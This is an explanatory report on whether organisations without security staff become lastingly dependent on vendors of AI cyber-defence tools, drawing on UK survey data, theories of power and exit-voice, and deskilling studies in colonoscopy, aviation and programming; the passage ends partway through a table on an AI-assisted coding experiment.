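# Does adopting AI cyber defences without in-house security staff create lasting dependence on vendors?

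## AI security tools and the organisations that have no one to run them

AI security tools use machine learning to detect attacks on an organisation's computers and, increasingly, to respond to them, for instance by locking an account or disconnecting a laptop from the network. Big companies add them to a security operations centre (SOC), an in-house or hired team that monitors systems for attacks and responds to them. Most organisations are smaller and have no such team. Some of them now buy AI tools too, or find them added to software they already pay for, but have no one on staff who can tell how well the tools work.

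A buyer depends on the vendor of an AI security tool if it could not restore the protection it needs, in acceptable time and at acceptable cost, if the vendor disappeared. The dependence is lasting when the arrangement itself keeps the buyer from gaining the means to leave. Many firms depend on an accountant without coming to harm. The concern with AI security tools is that the buyer loses, or never acquires, the ability to find out how often the system is wrong, to dispute what it reports, and to replace it.

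### One login, from log to response

Suppose someone signs in to an accounts clerk's email at 3:12 on a Tuesday morning, from a country where her thirty-person firm does no business. The password is correct. It could be the clerk on holiday, or someone who bought her password and is about to read the firm's invoices.

The email service records the sign-in as a raw log, a line of text giving the time, the account, the network address, the type of device and whether the user passed a second check, such as a code on a phone. Almost every system in the firm writes lines like it, thousands a day. Endpoint software, which runs on each laptop and server, also records which programs start and what they connect to, and can isolate the machine on command. Somebody has to decide which of these logs are worth collecting. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's adviser on cyber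 security, treats that decision as a separate stage. Its *Security operations centre (SOC) buyers guide* recommends using attack trees, which are diagrams of the routes an intruder could take. An organisation that switches on a vendor's AI mostly skips this stage, because the product collects whatever the vendor has set it to collect.

The lines then go to a central store, the SIEM (security information and event management tool). The NCSC describes a SIEM as taking in logs, correlating them, checking them against rules and putting out alerts. One common rule raises an alert when an account signs in from two places too far apart for anyone to have travelled between them in the time. Many engineers still write and adjust such rules by hand. A machine-learning system instead builds a statistical profile of the clerk's usual hours, countries and devices, and scores each new sign-in by how far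 it differs from that profile. The 3:12 sign-in from a new country gets a high score, so an alert appears.

The next step is triage, which separates the alerts that need investigation from those that can be closed. A junior analyst used to do this one alert at a time, checking whether the user had booked leave, whether the firm owned the device and whether anyone else had signed in from the same address, before closing the alert or passing it on. AI systems now collect much of this information within seconds and attach a verdict and a short written explanation. Some products also close harmless-looking alerts with no human involved.

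In triage, the system or a person can mistake a harmless event for an attack (a false positive) or a real attack for a harmless event (a false negative). A false positive could lock the clerk out of her email when she really is on holiday. Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. In an invented example, an organisation has 10,000 sign-ins a week, two of them malicious, and its detector catches both but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, which produces about 100 false alarms. Raising the detector's threshold would reduce the false alarms, but if it is raised far enough, the detector will also miss a real attack. Someone has to choose the threshold, and that person sees false positives far more easily, because a locked-out clerk complains within hours, while nobody complains about a missed attack until the money is gone.

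If the alert survives triage, an analyst investigates. They search the SIEM for everything else the account did that night, look for a new rule that forwards the clerk's mail to an outside address, which invoice thieves often set up, and check the endpoint record of her laptop. AI agents can now run these searches and draft the timeline, but they have less to go on when the answer depends on the business or its people. For example, no log shows that the clerk's mother lives in the country in question. CREST, the accreditation body for security firms, asks in its *SOC Critical Function Guide* (2022) for staff who deeply understand the risk to the business, and for a SOC made up mostly of experienced professionals.

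The last step is the response, such as ending the session, resetting the password, isolating the laptop and calling the bank. For some years, software has handled part of this with scripts that run a fixed series of steps when a given alert fires. This is called SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response). ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, notes in *How to Build a Great SOC* that vendors increasingly build it into other products. An AI system can also choose the steps and, depending on its settings, either carry them out at once or ask a person to approve them. In a firm of thirty, that person is probably the owner or the office manager, who may be asleep when the request arrives and would have no basis for rejecting it.

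### Three kinds of buyer

Buyers of these systems differ mainly in who can check the AI's work. A company with its own security operations centre adds AI to take over repetitive tasks. One medium-sized business interviewed for the UK government's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025* planned to use AI for routine tasks so that its team had time for harder ones. Analysts in such a team know how to triage alerts by hand, so they can check the AI's output by redoing a sample themselves.

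Other organisations hire a managed provider, an outside firm that runs detection and response for its customers. ISACA stresses that this kind of service still requires human analysts, along with regular tuning and testing. Those analysts work for the provider, and the customer may not know how much checking they still do. One security firm said in the UK interviews that most of the products behind its service now contained some AI, a change that had taken roughly twelve months.

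Lasting dependence is the greatest concern for organisations that have no specialist and no provider, and that switch on a vendor's AI and leave it running. Even switching it on may not be a deliberate choice. According to the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), AI often comes as a new feature in an update, which makes it harder for organisations with few resources to understand or control its introduction. Some of the security leads in the UK interviews had taken whatever AI their vendors added. Others wanted assurance that the tools worked but did not say how they would get it.

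### How many organisations lack the expertise

The best evidence comes from a UK telephone survey that Ipsos conducted between July and October 2024. It covered a representative sample of 1,061 businesses outside the security industry, as well as 197 charities and 111 public bodies. Ipsos asked the person responsible for cyber security in each organisation how confident they were of carrying out nine basic tasks, such as configuring a firewall or removing malware. The UK government counts an organisation as having a basic skills gap if that person lacks confidence in at least one task that the organisation has not outsourced. By this measure, 49% of businesses (about 699,000) had a gap. The measure of advanced skills gaps covers eight tasks, such as interpreting malicious code, and counts a lack of confidence only if the organisation considers the task at least somewhat important.

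| | All businesses | Large businesses | Charities | Public sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic skills gap | 49% | 13% | 59% | 14% |
| Advanced skills gap | 30% | 25% | 29% | 21% |
| Not confident of handling an attack, and not outsourcing it | 32% | 9% | 40% | 7% |
| Outsource at least one part of security | 31% | 49% | 24% | 58% |
| Of those, not confident of judging value for money | 23% | – | 40% | 13% |
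| Use a SOC | 15% | – | 11% | 39% |

The 49% includes any business with a gap in at least one task, even a firm that handles everything well except the secure transfer of personal data. A more serious limitation for measuring dependence is that outsourced tasks never count as gaps. A firm that hands its firewall to a contractor, and could not tell a good configuration from a bad one, is recorded as having no gap in that task. This is probably part of the reason public bodies, which outsource far more, appear to have so many fewer gaps than businesses. All the figures also reflect how confident respondents felt, not tested ability. On deploying autonomous cyber defences, the task closest to this report's subject, 14% of businesses had a gap and 13% had outsourced the job.

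Outsourcing is most common among medium-sized businesses, at 61% of those with 50 to 249 staff. Businesses that outsource anything usually hand over firewalls (85%), malware removal (83%) and incident response (82%), though only a fifth hand over every basic area. Of the businesses that outsource, 23% doubt their ability to judge value for money, which is perhaps fewer than expected. This does not show that the other 77% can audit their suppliers, because it is easier to form a view on value for money than on how many attacks a provider misses.

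The basic gap has no clear trend. It was 50% in the UK government's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2023* and 44% in the 2024 edition. In July 2026, *UK cyber bill risks failing without skills overhaul* (Salivio, 2026) reported a warning that still relied on the 49% figure. The article also gives a basic gap of 58% for government organisations, but the survey's figure for the public sector is 14%; 58% is the share of public bodies that outsource.

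In a newer sister survey, the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), Ipsos questioned 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025 and found that 48% had an outside security provider. The share was 44% among micro businesses (under ten staff), 64% among small, 70% among medium and 42% among large ones. The overall figure is well above the skills survey's 31%, probably because Ipsos asked about particular tasks in the skills survey and about having any provider in this one. In more than half of micro businesses, the person responsible for security was the owner, the chief executive or another senior manager, and in only 3% it was someone in an IT role. According to the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report*, organisations with fewer than 50 employees typically employ no security or IT professional, and they are the overwhelming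 majority of businesses and charities.

International figures are weaker evidence. A World Economic Forum survey gathered 804 usable responses from 92 countries in August and September 2025. A lack of skills and expertise was among the greatest obstacles to resilience for 46% of small organisations and 29% of large ones. Respondents could pick up to three obstacles, so the 46% is the share that named skills as a main concern, not the share without experts. The survey also defines "small" as annual revenue under $250 million, which includes companies that could well afford a security team. Of the respondents, 316 were chief information security officers, a post that the firm of thirty does not have. In a separate question, 65% of organisations in Latin America and the Caribbean and 63% in sub-Saharan Africa said that they lacked critical people and skills to meet their current security objectives.

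It is harder to estimate how many organisations run AI defences with nobody to oversee them. In the World Economic Forum survey, 77% had adopted AI for security, most often to detect phishing, and 54% named insufficient knowledge or skills as an obstacle to deploying it. But most organisations in the British interviews of late 2025 said they used no AI for defence. Part of the difference is because the Forum's respondents come from larger and better-staffed organisations. Some of the British interviewees may also have had AI without knowing it, since common products such as Microsoft Defender include it.

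### Missing skills and missing people

Britain's shortage of security professionals has eased, so it probably does not fully explain why some organisations have no one to run these tools. The UK government distinguishes a skills shortage, meaning too few skilled people working in or applying for security jobs, from a skills gap, meaning that those workers and applicants lack skills the work requires. The estimated yearly shortfall of people fell from 14,100 in the 2022 edition of the government's skills survey to 3,800 in the 2025 edition, and the share of recruiting security firms with a hard-to-fill vacancy dropped from 70% to 54% in two years. ITPro's *‘Really positive signs’* reports an analysis by the security company Socura, which found that there is now one security professional for every 68 UK businesses, compared with one for every 196 in 2021. The Irish Times' *The evolving cyber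 workforce and the gap between skills and demand* (2026) likewise describes a move away from a general shortage, with demand growing for particular expertise in cloud security, incident response and AI.

None of this does much for a firm that would not have advertised a security job. Even if all 3,800 places were filled and each recruit went to a different business with a basic skills gap, only about one in 184 such businesses would get someone.

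Cost explains why some organisations have no one to run these tools. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one analyst on duty around the clock takes at least five full-time staff. At £55,000 each, the median salary in British security job adverts in 2024, that comes to £275,000 a year before any software. A firm of thirty may need less. The NCSC considers it enough for some organisations to collect logs in case of an incident, and one of its security architects has argued that many buyers overspend on fancy software. UKAuthority's *NCSC updates guidance on security operations centres* reports a post in which he wrote that the right logs, a SIEM with some rules and "some keen eyes" will often do. Even this simpler setup needs someone to monitor it, and the firm of thirty has no one to do so.

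### What the buyer would have otherwise

That leaves a managed provider, an AI product, or very little protection. The UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* counts 2,603 security firms, up 20% in a year, though by no means all of them sell monitoring. Organisations with small teams particularly value a provider's cover outside working hours, which is when the clerk's account signed in. But interviewees for the skills survey found the market confusing, and one complained that some small IT support companies had rebranded themselves as security specialists without understanding the tools they sold.

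Many businesses also have very little protection. More than half of micro businesses have no outside security provider, and only 21% have a formal plan for dealing with an incident. Across businesses of all sizes, the UK government found that 81% had up-to-date malware protection and 74% had firewalls, but only 32% had used a security monitoring tool in the past year. This is weak protection when attackers are making more use of AI. One small firm, which presumably had no one able to assess an AI security product, told interviewers that it would look at one if somebody brought it out, but would first want the AI to hold something like an accountant's qualification.

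For the clerk's employer, an AI system that sometimes closes the wrong alert is fairly compared with what would otherwise have happened to the 3:12 sign-in. An analyst at a good provider might have caught it, but without a provider it would most likely have gone unread in a log.

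## What would make the dependence lasting

Even if an AI system protects the clerk's employer better than an unread log would, the firm may be unable to do without the system's vendor five years later. People usually call this dependence, but they also use the word for several other conditions, some of them harmless.

### Reliance, dependence, lock-in and skill loss

Relying on a supplier just means using it, so a company can rely on an AI product without depending on it. For example, a company with its own security operations centre may let the product triage every alert, while its analysts redo fifty of them by hand each week and could take over the rest with some overtime.

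A buyer is dependent on a vendor if it could not restore its protection soon enough or cheaply enough without the vendor. Dependence always involves reliance, but it can occur without lock-in or skill loss. For example, a hotel on a small island may depend on the only internet provider there. The hotel is not locked in, because there is no better or cheaper provider to switch to, and it has not lost any skills, because its staff never knew how to lay a cable.

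Lock-in means staying with a supplier because switching costs too much, even though a better or cheaper one exists. For example, a firm may overpay for payroll software for years because moving its records would cost more than it would save. The firm is locked in but not dependent, because if the software company went bankrupt, a payroll bureau could pay the staff that same week.

A security team can lose skills without depending on a vendor. If it writes its own program to close routine alerts, its analysts may be unable to triage by hand three years later, but no outsider can take the program away. Organisations that never had a security team instead face never-skilling, which means failing to acquire a skill because a machine did the work from the start.

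### If the supplier vanished today

A buyer can test for dependence by asking whether it could restore a chosen level of detection, within a chosen time and budget, if its supplier vanished today. The answer depends heavily on those choices. The firm of thirty might want software or a person to check every suspicious sign-in within an hour, day or night. It might accept a week without this and be able to spend £5,000 on the change. If it could accept six months without monitoring, it would depend on almost no supplier.

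A firm can lose access to an AI security tool even if the supplier stays in business. In *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Aybars Tuncdogan notes that vendor policy, pricing, safety rules and export controls could all affect Britain's access to the best AI security tools. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) similarly warns that siding with the US or China does not guarantee a country access to the most advanced models in a crisis. A firm of thirty people is unlikely to get higher priority than a country.

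European financial supervisors considered how easy each IT provider was to replace when they chose which ones to oversee directly, according to Verbond van Verzekeraars' *European regulators publish list of critical ICT service providers under DORA*, a notice from the Dutch insurers' association. ECB Banking Supervision (2025), the part of the European Central Bank that oversees large banks, reports that for 2023 banks rated 17.7% of their critical contracts with outside suppliers as easy to substitute, 73.7% as difficult and 8.6% as impossible. Of the difficult ones, about 95% would also be difficult or impossible to bring back in-house. These contracts cover much more than security, and the ratings are the banks' own. Still, large banks employ plenty of specialists, so expertise alone evidently does not prevent dependence.

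Asking once shows only whether a buyer is dependent now. To find out whether the dependence is lasting, the buyer has to ask again a year later, and again after that. Dependence is lasting if the answer doesn't improve as the arrangement continues. The banks' ratings show no clear trend. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of contracts rated easy to substitute fell from 20.3%, but the share rated impossible to substitute also fell, from 12.5%. The test also requires following individual contracts as they age, which these totals don't do.

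Three simpler cases show how the test works. A shopkeeper whose alarm company shut down could probably get another alarm within a week or two, and pay a guard until then. Switching would be no harder after ten years with the old company, because alarms are much alike and the shopkeeper can test a new one by opening the back door while it is on. So the shop relies on its alarm company but does not depend on it, even though nobody there knows how the alarm works.

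A clinic that sends blood samples to an outside laboratory could not easily do the tests itself, because it would need machines and trained staff. In a city, it could switch to another laboratory with a few days' delay. In a remote area with only one laboratory within reach, the clinic is dependent and will probably be just as dependent in ten years, but because of distance rather than the contract. The test for lasting dependence therefore has a weakness, since an answer that never improves shows that dependence has lasted but not that the arrangement made it last. Showing that would require comparing the clinic with a similar one that had no such contract. The clinic's doctors can also still partly check the laboratory's work by sending two halves of a sample under different names and comparing the results.

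A firm that splits its offices between two security providers, each able to take over the other's half, passes the test easily, even if it has no specialist of its own. It may also learn something about false negatives when one provider reports a phishing campaign that the other missed. However, this arrangement costs more than a single contract, and it fails if both providers run on the same AI model and that model becomes unavailable. Tuncdogan proposes that Britain build a platform that can switch between models, partly to have a fallback if access to one becomes unreliable.

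The firm of thirty, with its vendor's AI and no provider, might do well on time and budget, because it could switch on a rival product in an afternoon. Its difficulty is the level of detection. The new product would have to learn the clerk's habits from scratch, and nobody at the firm could tell whether it caught as large a share of attacks as the old one, because nobody there knows what that share was. Unless someone at the firm learns to check the results, it will be no better able to make that comparison after three years than it was on the first day.

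### When dependence does no harm

Most everyday dependence does little harm because customers can judge quality and switch suppliers. If an office caterer starts serving worse food, the staff notice, and the caterer knows the company could hire a competitor. Without competitors, the staff would still notice, but the company could not replace the caterer. If the staff could not judge the food, having competitors would help little, because the caterer could cut corners without losing customers.

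Many vendors sell AI security products, but buyers find it hard to judge their quality because missed attacks go unnoticed. A firm of thirty people may get some protection from using the same product as a large bank, since the vendor has to satisfy the bank's analysts to keep its business. I would not put much weight on this, because the bank's engineers may have spent months adjusting settings that the small firm never touched.

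### The argument in six premises

For organisations with no security staff, the argument that AI defences create lasting and harmful dependence has six premises. Each is followed by what seems the best objection to it.

1. Buyers who start with AI do not build expertise of their own. But most of them would not have built any without it, and an office manager who reads the AI's explanations may learn more than one who never opens a log.
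2. Without expertise, they cannot audit the system. Yet firms with no accountant hire auditors, and a buyer could likewise pay a tester to stage a harmless attack and see whether the system reports it.
3. Without an audit, they have no evidence with which to contest a verdict, a price or a contract term. A regulator, an insurer or a group of customers might do this for them.
4. They cannot replace the system, because they cannot compare it with its rivals or tell whether a new one works. However, choosing a product takes much less knowledge than running a security team, and a buyer can follow published tests.
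5. These inabilities sustain one another, since a buyer who cannot audit sees no failures and so has no reason to hire someone who can. Buying just one of the missing abilities from outside could break the circle, and a serious breach may well prompt a firm to do so.
6. The result is worse than what the buyer would realistically have had otherwise. But that is often no monitoring at all, and a detector that nobody can audit still catches some attacks.

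Premises 1 and 2 are enough to show that small buyers do not know how well their systems work. Showing that their dependence lasts also requires the claim that they cannot replace the system, and some reason why this does not change. It does not require the claims about contesting and harm, since a firm that wins every dispute over its bill may still be unable to leave its vendor. Premise 6 matters for whether small buyers should avoid AI defences. If it is false, they should probably buy them, and lasting dependence becomes a reason to negotiate better terms, such as a right to take their logs with them.

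The argument can't easily do without Premise 1, because the AI has to be the reason buyers build no expertise. The firm of thirty would probably have built none anyway. It stays dependent, but the AI didn't cause that, just as the laboratory didn't cause the clinic's remoteness. The premise is more plausible for a growing company that would otherwise have hired its first security specialist at, say, 150 staff, but keeps putting it off because the AI seems adequate.

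### Power as the other side of dependence

Economists have modelled how switching costs keep customers from changing suppliers and when firms let rarely used skills lapse. But three older theories, none of them about security, address the premises more directly.

The sociologist Richard Emerson, in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), argued that power belongs to a relationship and not to a person or group. In Emerson's account, one party depends on another more heavily the more it wants something that the other helps to provide, and less heavily the more easily it can get this elsewhere. The cost of the alternatives counts too. Emerson left open exactly how the two factors combine, but equated one side's power with the other side's dependence:

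P(vendor over buyer) = D(buyer on vendor)

P(buyer over vendor) = D(vendor on buyer)

The difference between the two is the vendor's power advantage. Suppose a vendor has 20,000 customers of equal size. If the firm of thirty leaves, the vendor loses 0.005% of its revenue, but if the vendor withdraws, the firm loses all its monitoring. Power in this sense is the amount of resistance one side could overcome, whether or not it tries, so a vendor that has never raised its price may still have a good deal of power. This supports premise 3, because a buyer with no alternative has little to threaten the vendor with in a dispute, and it explains why premise 4 matters so much.

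However, Emerson also thought that unbalanced relationships were unstable, which counts against the claim that the dependence lasts. The weaker side can want less of what the stronger side provides, find other sources, give the stronger side more reason to value the relationship, or join with others so that the stronger side has fewer alternatives. The firm of thirty could delete customer data it does not need, so that it has less to protect, or pay for a second provider. It can hardly make itself important to the vendor, but a trade association could negotiate for a thousand such firms at once.

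Emerson distinguished these steps from what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker side changes its values so that the other's demands hurt less. A firm that comes to regard yearly price rises as normal has done this, but it is just as dependent as before. In Emerson's example about children's play, the weaker child gradually senses its dependence by missing out on games. A buyer of AI security may get no such warning, because it does not notice the attacks its system misses. If so, the pressure to restore the balance could be much weaker than Emerson expected.

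### Exit and voice

In a 1970 book, the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that customers can respond to declining quality through exit (leaving for another supplier) or voice (complaining or otherwise pressing the supplier to improve). He treated exit as generally free, except for loyal customers, and voice as usually taking time and effort. In a 1974 essay looking back on the book, reprinted as *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (Hirschman, 1980), he revised this view in two ways that bear on AI security.

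Hirschman admitted that he had too readily assumed customers could leave freely. A firm that buys a specialised input often spends time and money teaching the supplier what it needs, and would have to do so again with a new one. This supports premise 4, although Hirschman drew the more hopeful conclusion that both sides then have more reason to settle their differences by talking.

The essay also discusses markets in which buyers know far less than sellers about quality, drawing on Kenneth Arrow's work on medical services, drugs and cars, and on Richard Nelson and Michael Krashinsky's study of day care. In such markets neither exit nor voice is likely to protect the buyer adequately, and the usual remedies are public intervention or self-policing by sellers. This is the best theoretical support for premises 3 and 4 together, because a buyer who cannot judge quality knows neither what to complain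 about nor which seller to switch to. Hirschman added that dissatisfied customers may circulate among equally poor suppliers, each gaining new customers as fast as it loses old ones. A buyer that changes vendors every two years may therefore still have the same problem.

Later research on voice mostly concerns services that customers can judge, since they know when a flight is late or a phone line is dead. *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) models voice as more likely in concentrated markets and tests this with tweets to major US airlines. *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior* (Beard, Macher and Mayo) uses complaints about local telephone service and finds considerable support for Hirschman, but shows that theory alone cannot settle how competition affects complaints. In AI security, complaints are mostly about false positives, so a vendor that responds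 only to complaints would have reason to make its system less sensitive, and the system might then miss more attacks.

There is some evidence that companies with less capability of their own also manage suppliers less well. Handley (2012) analysed 198 outsourcing initiatives and found that greater capability loss was associated with worse results and hindered efforts to build a committed, cooperative relationship with the provider. This fits premises 3 and 4, but these companies had given up abilities they once had, whereas the firm of thirty never had any. Poor management could also explain part of the result by causing both the lost capability and the trouble with providers.

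### Why missing knowledge stays missing

Neither Emerson nor Hirschman explains why a buyer would not simply learn the skills it lacks. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) offer the most useful explanation in *Absorptive Capacity*. They define absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use, and they argue that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. They draw partly on psychology, citing a study in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP.

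Cohen and Levinthal call the extreme case lockout, in which a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never catch up. The firm does not understand the signals that would show what it is missing, so its beliefs about the field tend not to change. New knowledge also builds on old, so each year of delay makes it more expensive to reach a given level. This argument is close to premise 5 and also supports premises 1 and 2. Cohen and Levinthal write that "the firm needs to have some absorptive capacity already to value it appropriately". An owner who has never seen a proper investigation of an alert may not realise that the AI's two-line explanation leaves anything out.

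They also doubt that firms can buy the ability by hiring consultants or new staff, at least where it has to fit in with the rest of the business. Some of the knowledge is specific to the firm, and people learn it only by working there. A single expert may not be enough, because colleagues need some background to understand the expert's advice. This weakens the objection that a small buyer can hire an outside tester. The tester can show that the system missed a staged attack, but someone at the firm still has to decide which attacks would matter and what to do about the result.

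The theory fits security imperfectly, however. Cohen and Levinthal were writing about research and development, where firms compete to exploit new ideas, whereas the firm of thirty only wants to keep thieves out of its email. They also allow that a firm's own research adds nothing to its absorptive capacity if the firm can take in outside knowledge without specialised expertise. An AI that explained its verdicts clearly and accurately reported its own error rate might bring security closer to that case, though the buyer would still need a way to check the reported rate.

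Whole countries face a similar problem. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #3 Cyberdefense and AI in Developing Economies* (2025) records a panel agreeing that a lack of skilled people was the main constraint on cyber defence in developing economies. One speaker, Ram Mohan of the internet company Identity Digital, thought that these countries could overtake richer ones because defence now depends mainly on knowledge. To escape lockout this way, they would first have to develop the skills, an investment that Cohen and Levinthal expect latecomers to find expensive and hard to value.

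None of these theories supports premise 6, because none compares a dependent buyer with an unprotected one. The World Economic Forum's *How we enhance cybersecurity defences before the attackers in an AGI world* (2025) argues against the premise because defenders who do not speed up their use of AI will, in its view, cede the initiative to attackers. On the developing-economies panel, the attorney Philipp Grabensee went further and urged poorer countries to make deals quickly for access to American or Chinese language models. Grabensee was in effect recommending dependence, on the grounds that these countries could not build such models themselves and would be worse off without them.

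## Losing a skill and never acquiring it: evidence from medicine, programming and aviation

Premise 1 is that buyers who start with AI do not build their own expertise. Much of the research people cite for this concerns deskilling, in which people who were good at a task get worse because a machine now does it. The firm of thirty has nobody who was good at triage to begin with, so its problem, if it has one, is never-skilling, in which people never learn the task. Researchers have studied this less, and mostly in experiments lasting under an hour.

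### What would count as evidence

To show deskilling, researchers have to measure how well people do a task unaided before they get the tool and again after they have used it for a while. A comparison group without the tool helps, because performance also changes with workload and the cases people see. To show never-skilling, researchers have to let some beginners learn with the tool and others without it, then test them all unaided. Testing beginners before and after isn't enough, because they can improve and still end up far less skilled than ordinary practice would have made them.

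Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define a quantity that covers both cases, which they call the skilling effect. It compares people who have just lost their help with the same people as they would have been if they had never had any:

skilling effect at time t = Y(help until t, none at t) − Y(no help at any time)

Here Y is the quality of the outcome, averaged over everyone in the study. In an invented example, an analyst catches 80 of 100 staged attacks by hand. After a year with AI she catches 70 unaided, but she would still have caught 80 had she kept working by hand, so the skilling effect is −10. A trainee who starts at 20 and reaches 50 unaided after a year with AI, but would have reached 70 without it, has a skilling effect of −20 despite having lost no skill. A negative effect can therefore mean either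 deskilling, as with the analyst, or never-skilling, as with the trainee, and the starting score is needed to tell which.

Nobody can observe the same person both with and without a year of algorithmic assistance, so Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial that randomly assigns people to have it throughout, never have it, or gain or lose it at staggered dates. Few existing trials come close to this design. Of the 274 randomised trials of such assistance that they reviewed, only 51 dealt in any way with how people's behaviour changes over repeated use.

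### Two colonoscopy studies

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that installed such a system in late 2021 and switched it on or off depending on the date. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the system was installed. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies before the study, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before installation and in 22.4% afterwards. After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding one had fallen by 31% (95%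 confidence interval 11% to 47%).

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. It found no significant change between the first phase and the last.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
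| Unaided colonoscopies | 795 before, 648 after | 1,753 before, 1,521 after |
| Timing of the second measurement | While the doctors still used AI on other days | After the AI was gone |
| What counted as a find | An adenoma of any size | A polyp that the doctor judged to be 5 mm or larger |
| Detection, experienced doctors | 28.4% to 22.4% | 28.3% to 27.2% |
| Detection, inexperienced doctors | – | 31.9% to 36.3% |

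Both results could be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days but still used it on others, and they may have got used to waiting for it to point things out. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear some time after doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors had changed a habit more than lost a skill, and a security team in the same position could probably recover after losing its vendor. Neither study shows how long recovery takes.

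The studies also counted different things. Doctors who look less carefully probably miss small growths first, and the Norwegian measure ignored anything under 5 mm. The Polish data fit this explanation, because the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy did not change. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have relied on AI enough to lose any skill, since they found no more polyps with it than without it (26.7% against 28.3%), and some users found its sound signal disturbing.

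Chance could also account for part of the difference. The Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the Polish one. The apparent gain among inexperienced doctors mostly reflects which of them did the colonoscopies. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer in the last phase, and those three had started with the lowest detection rates. If all seven had kept their original rates, the group's figure would still have risen to about 36%. The group also saw fewer patients with inflammatory bowel disease, in whom doctors find such polyps less often.

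The Polish study also has weaknesses. The number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 after, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. Colonoscopies with AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also below the old unaided rate, although that difference could be chance. This could be because doctors were rushed, or because they had lost skill and the AI made up for only part of the loss. The 19 doctors included five women, who accounted for much of the fall in the unaided rate. Their rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's fell by 2.9 percentage points, which could also be chance.

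In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpreted the result more mildly. They suggested that doctors with a reliable tool might practise spotting polyps less and pay more attention to other parts of the job, and that this would be harmful only if the hospital failed to preserve the skills needed when the tool is absent or wrong. The Polish researchers replied that they had meant their study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, likewise treated the finding as a signal rather than a demonstrated effect. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced, although the doctors may have been improving anyway over that time.

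These studies make it plausible that experts who still use AI at other times look less carefully when they work without it. They give little reason to think that experts lose the ability for good. They also don't settle whether AI keeps beginners from acquiring the skill in the first place (never-skilling). The inexperienced Norwegian doctors detected polyps at much the same rate in their last phase as in their first, about 17 months earlier. They might have improved over those months if they hadn't used AI, but the study had no comparison group to test this.

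### Which skills pilots keep

Automation has done much of airline pilots' work for decades, so studies of pilots may show the effects of longer exposure to it. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation switched off. Werfelman (2015) reports in *Use It or Lose It* that the pilots were still good at scanning their instruments and controlling the aircraft by hand, even when they said they rarely practised. They were weaker at mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display.

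Pilots had the worst problems when all the automation was off and they had to remember where they were, where they were going and where they should have been. Casner told Inside Science that this was "flat-out intellectual work". The researchers concluded that pilots may keep these skills only if they stay mentally engaged while the automation is on.

This evidence is also limited because the experiment compared levels of automation, not pilots before and after years of using it, so a weak skill may have been weak from the start. In their reply to the letters, the Polish colonoscopy researchers cited Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016) as showing that too much automation had reduced pilots' manual skills. That is hard to reconcile with Casner's finding about manual control, unless "manual skills" includes the mental side of flying by hand.

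For security, the mental skills matter more. To work out what an intruder did overnight, an analyst has to piece together scattered logs and revise the account as new ones turn up. This is closer to a pilot navigating without a map than to one handling the controls. If the pattern holds, a security team that watches AI do its investigations would probably remember how to search the SIEM long after it had become slow at interpreting the results.

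### Learning with the answer at hand

Experiments on beginners come closer to the situation of the firm of thirty. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied programmers learning Trio, a library, or package of ready-made code, for the programming language Python. According to Anthropic, the AI company that ran the trial, the 52 participants were mostly junior software engineers who used Python every week but had never used Trio. They had 35 minutes to build two features with it, and half had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

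The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the other group averaged 67%. The gap was widest on debugging (finding errors in code and working out why it fails). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The AI group wasn't clearly faster partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

Results within the AI group varied a great deal. The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted these participants by how they had used the assistant:

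| Way of using the AI | People | Minutes taken | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it do everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began by asking questions, then handed over all the work | 4 | 22 | 35% |
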